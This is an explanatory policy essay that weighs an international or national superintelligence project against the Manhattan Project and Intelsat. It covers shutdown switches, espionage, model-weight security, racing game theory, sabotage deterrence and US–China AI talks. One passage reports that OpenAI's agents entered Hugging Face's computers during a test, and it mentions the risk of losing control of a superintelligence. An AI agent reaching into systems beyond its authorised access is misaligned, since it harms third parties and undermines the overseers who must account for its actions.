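The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders, and those eight could not outvote it. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would still get cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

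Forethought also wants physical safeguards against the United States. Half of the data centres would be in other member countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The trained model would be encrypted, with a part held in each country, so nobody could use it unless two-thirds of the founding countries agreed. Forethought is not certain the encryption is technically possible.

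Compared with a purely American project, this plan would make it harder for one president to misuse AI, and it would give other countries a reason to cooperate. It would also be slower and more bureaucratic, and would give more people access to its secrets. Compared with several regulated companies, it would reduce racing but concentrate power. Forethought tentatively prefers it to both, but has serious concerns about how unusual it would be and how well it would make decisions.

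The United States would have more reason to share control than it did in 1964. European governments considered building a rival satellite system but realised they could not. Today the Netherlands and South Korea supply chipmaking machines and memory that American AI developers cannot easily replace. Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips, would not be a founder, because Forethought hopes that excluding it would make China more willing to join. Leaving Taiwan out would give up one of the coalition's strongest means of holding the United States to its promises.

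Intelsat is a less reassuring precedent where military power is involved. Countries' armed forces built separate satellites, so Intelsat's members, unlike the Manhattan Project's partners, never had to share control of a weapon. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945. A year later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from most American nuclear information. Few members of Congress knew of the secret agreement, and Britain could not enforce it.

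Forethought's switches and encryption would give America's partners a means of enforcement that Britain lacked, but they would have to be ready before the project produced an AI worth seizing. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and an American government that had decided to break the treaty would try to disable the switches first.

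## Could one AI project be kept secret, and how would rivals respond?

The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from the public, nearly all of Congress and most of its own workers, but not from the Soviet Union. Harry Truman learned the full story only after he became President in April 1945, by which time Soviet scientists had been reading stolen reports about the project for two years.

### Spies at Los Alamos

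Soviet intelligence obtained the MAUD Committee's findings in London in autumn 1941, almost a year before the Manhattan Engineer District existed. Its best source was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and communist who had fled from Germany to Britain. He came to the United States with the British scientists, and the Americans relied on British assurances that he was trustworthy. He worked on gaseous diffusion in New York and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

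Theodore Hall, a physicist who joined Los Alamos at 18, approached Soviet agents on his own initiative in October 1944 because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed on sketches of the moulds for the explosive charges. Security officers did not catch Hall, Greenglass or Klaus Fuchs during the war, although they suspected Joseph Rotblat, who was innocent. Fuchs confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers had begun to read wartime Soviet telegrams. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth spy at the laboratory, an engineer named Oscar Seborer.

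Compartmentalisation limited what Greenglass could reveal, and his sketches were crude. But compartmentalisation did little to stop Fuchs and Hall, who belonged to the scientific staff and could discuss the design with their colleagues. The same open discussion helped Los Alamos solve the implosion problem.

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission. He took this as a sign that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April to warn him.

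### Four years of monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from it a few days later. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953, and Groves had expected the Soviet Union to need as long as twenty years. Bush and Conant were more accurate when they told Stimson in September 1944 that another capable country could catch up in three or four years.

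Most historians estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concludes that Soviet scientists could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. In 1951, a congressional committee estimated the saving at 18 months or more.

Spying could not save more time because the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium and at first had very little uranium. In 1945 a Soviet search team found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet scientists' leader, thought this saved about a year, so the captured uranium may have helped nearly as much as the stolen design.

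### What the Alsos mission found

The Americans knew much less about Germany's nuclear work than the Soviet Union knew about theirs. In autumn 1943 Groves set up an intelligence unit, the Alsos mission, to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out what German physicists had done. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg in late November 1944 and went through the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a member of the German uranium programme. The papers showed that German research was still at an early stage and that Germany had no bomb project of comparable size.

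Goudsmit later recalled telling an officer on Groves's staff that the Americans would not have to use their own bomb. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it. By then the project's plants were close to producing enough material for a bomb. Proof that there was no race might have changed the 1942 decision to build them, but that proof was in Weizsäcker's papers, which the Allies could not read until they captured the city where he kept them.

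### Would one AI project be easier to protect?

A merged AI project would have fewer security systems for a thief to break into and fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any one company, and access to the government's best protection. But Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single project would attract more serious attacks, which might also begin earlier, before the project's defences were ready. A very large project could even be easier to infiltrate than several small ones, because every extra employee or building gives a spy another opportunity.

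Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 20 per cent chance each year of stealing a model from each of five developers, and that its attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in a year is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Merging the five would therefore reduce the risk of theft as long as the merged project's annual risk stayed below 67 per cent, which is more than three times the risk for one company.

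That calculation applies to a thief who would be satisfied with any of the five models. Criminals and smaller states might be, so Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would protect dangerous models better from them than from China. China has far more skilled hackers and spies, and a merger would give it a stronger motive. The government could also leave the companies separate and require each to meet strict security standards. The companies might comply because the profits from advanced AI would easily cover the cost.

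Strict security also slows research. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that disconnecting a project's computers from the internet and watching its staff closely could keep talented people from joining. Even then, an employee might help a foreign government because of bribery, blackmail or conviction. Hall and Fuchs acted from conviction, and such people are hard to find by looking for debts or unexplained money. Researchers' opinions about AI also change quickly, so someone who joined willingly might later decide that no single country should control it.

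### What could a rival see?

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a government could hide a project to build superintelligence. Foreign intelligence services could watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. These signs would show some things better than others:

| Sign | What a rival could learn | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| New data centres and power lines | The most computing the site could provide | Whether the computers are training a new model or serving customers |
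| Large orders for chips | The size and timing of an expansion | How the project uses chips that companies already own |
| Researchers who move or stop publishing | That secret work has probably begun | Whether the work is succeeding |
| Models on sale | How capable the public versions are | What the developer has not released |

Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million chips in their hypothetical national project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. The true figure is probably higher. Rivals can photograph buildings and cooling equipment on that scale by satellite, which Germany could not do with Oak Ridge. A rival would also notice if dozens of well-known researchers left their companies for a guarded site, much as Flyorov noticed the missing papers.

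Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that outsiders could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI because only such a project would need the very largest data centres. Evidence from 2026 makes this doubtful. Companies train frontier models and serve customers with the same kinds of chips, and a training run uses only a small share of them. A government that pooled chips already in use might not need any new buildings. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power.

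A rival would therefore probably know that a national project existed but not how close it was to success. American leaders were in a similar position with Germany in 1942, and they assumed the worst.

### Would the first superintelligence be decisive?

The case for racing assumes that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, meaning it could defeat any country without superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept this premise for the sake of argument, but say it depends on two conditions. AI would have to increase military power very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence by stopping an enemy from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

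Even the atomic bomb did not clearly meet the first condition. The United States had fewer than a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. That June the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, although it had no bomb. The Americans and their allies supplied the city by air for almost a year instead of threatening a nuclear attack to reopen the roads. The monopoly was less useful than one might expect because the weapons were few, the Soviet army in Europe was large and American leaders were reluctant to start another war.

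Leads in AI have so far been shorter, with Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months. An army also needs time to turn a better model into weapons, software and trained units. Much faster automated research could produce a sudden jump, but nobody has yet seen one.

Nuclear deterrence is an even greater obstacle. One Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles, so an attacker that destroyed nearly all of China's nuclear forces could still lose several cities. A superintelligence might find submarines in sensor data or break into command systems, but its owner would need aircraft, ships and weapons to act on what it found, and could not rehearse the attack on the real targets. The premise may be true of some future system, but it requires much more than building a very capable model first.

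However, a government could act on the premise without firmly believing it. If Chinese leaders thought an American project had even a 10 per cent chance of making their nuclear weapons useless, they might consider the risk intolerable.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the premise makes racing dangerous for the country that expects to win. Its rival would have a reason to attack before the project was complete. An AI strong enough to defeat every army would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. They would probably have had little time to learn to control it, because only very fast progress could have put them so far ahead. The few people in charge would also have an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in their own country.

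Espionage makes the danger of war harder to avoid. The United States gains little lead from its project if Chinese spies can steal the results, but China has more reason to use force if they cannot. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might keep a lead without China using force. China might not understand what was at stake, the United States might hide its progress, or China might think it could still win. They reject the first because Americans would then have no race to fear, and the second because the project would be too large to hide. The third would require a race so close that neither side could risk slowing down for safety.

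### Two ways to rank the outcomes

Levin and Maas think governments would face a prisoner's dilemma once a sprint to AGI looked feasible. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would instead create a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too.

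The table uses Katzke and Futerman's payoffs for the trust dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma changes only the value of winning alone, from 2 to 12. The first number in each pair is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. (Katzke and Futerman print the unequal pairs the other way round, which does not fit their explanation.)

| United States | China | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
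|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 2, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Holds back | Races | 0, 2 | 0, 12 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back in the trust dilemma, the United States gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing, so it has no reason to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would get 12 by racing. If China races, the United States should race in both dilemmas, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The trust dilemma therefore has two stable outcomes, both countries holding back or both racing, while the prisoner's dilemma is stable only when both race.

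The payoffs also determine how much trust is necessary. If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States can expect 10p from holding back too and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from racing. Holding back is therefore better when p is more than one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. Inspectors could provide that much confidence without being certain of catching every violation, which is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be enough.

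But the result depends heavily on the payoffs. In their table, being left behind is only one point worse than a race. If superintelligence put a country at its rival's mercy, the difference might be much larger. With a payoff of −20 for being left behind, the United States should hold back only if it is more than 72 per cent confident that China will too, which would require far better verification.

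Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational government races to build superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Racing carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and holding back carries 20 per cent, so it races. An agreement that reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project below 10 per cent would reverse the decision. The example leaves out the risk that racing would start a war, which would be another reason to hold back.

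Both governments also have to rank the outcomes this way. If the United States prefers winning alone and China prefers mutual restraint, the United States will race and China will have to follow.

Countries can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma when they face it repeatedly, because each can punish cheating in the next round. The threat of punishment would not work if the winner of the first round could dominate the loser for good. A decisive advantage would therefore make restraint both more valuable and harder to enforce.

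Katzke and Futerman cite a study by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, which found that arms control is rare because the inspections that prove compliance can also reveal military secrets. An early attempt to control atomic weapons failed over a related problem of trust. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority inspect nuclear plants everywhere, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the plan had failed by the end of the year.

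### Would rivals sabotage it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would not let one country reach superintelligence alone. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They expected rivals to start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, and, if that failed, attack power supplies or bomb data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and used it to argue against an AI Manhattan Project.

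One weakness of the comparison with the Cold War is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody would notice, while deterrence by sabotage requires a government to strike first, based on a guess about what is happening inside a rival's computers. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that a government might miss a real breakthrough or attack because of one that never happened. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubted deterrence by sabotage in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information.

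The Second World War provides a precedent for sabotage. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the heavy-water equipment at a plant supplying Germany's reactor research. The plant was working again within months, so American aircraft bombed it that November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water in February 1944. The Allies took these risks to stop a German bomb, although Germany was not building one.

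The Allies were already at war with Germany when they attacked its nuclear programme. Between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, some Americans favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but the government never did. Attacking a nuclear power today would be much riskier. China might corrupt an American training run and hope that engineers blamed a software fault, but a missile strike on a data centre in Texas could start a nuclear war.

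Sabotage seems more likely to delay a project than to end it. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret nuclear programme. A merged AI project would be easier to delay than five companies if it put its computers and researchers in one place. Groves spread the Manhattan Project's plants across the country and built two kinds of bomb, so the loss of one site would not have ended the project. China could also interrupt the supply of new chips by blockading Taiwan, although this would hurt many other countries and its own economy.

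### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on AI under Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time. At the end of Xi's state visit that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence".

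The governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest two examples, an AI agent breaking into foreign computers and an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The American force on superintelligence has begun to set up a system for such reports.

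Such a channel could make a mistaken response to supposed sabotage less likely, though it would not limit anyone's AI development. If an American company's agents entered a Chinese power company's computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's, Chinese officials might think they were under attack. A quick, credible explanation could stop them from retaliating, but it would have to come from people who knew what the agents had done. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took days to find out.

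Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In its account, China said only that AI should remain under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had already agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers more kinds of operation, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military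 AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

The two sides planned a second round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the dialogue should help the countries avoid misunderstandings and share methods of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Shared testing methods could eventually help inspectors, but neither government has proposed letting the other check what it is training. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it less reason to accept limits.

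American policy also points towards competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC that keeping a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and at the summit Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good". Public remarks are weak evidence of what leaders privately fear. But a government that believed both claims would value winning more than mutual restraint, and better inspections alone would not persuade it to hold back.
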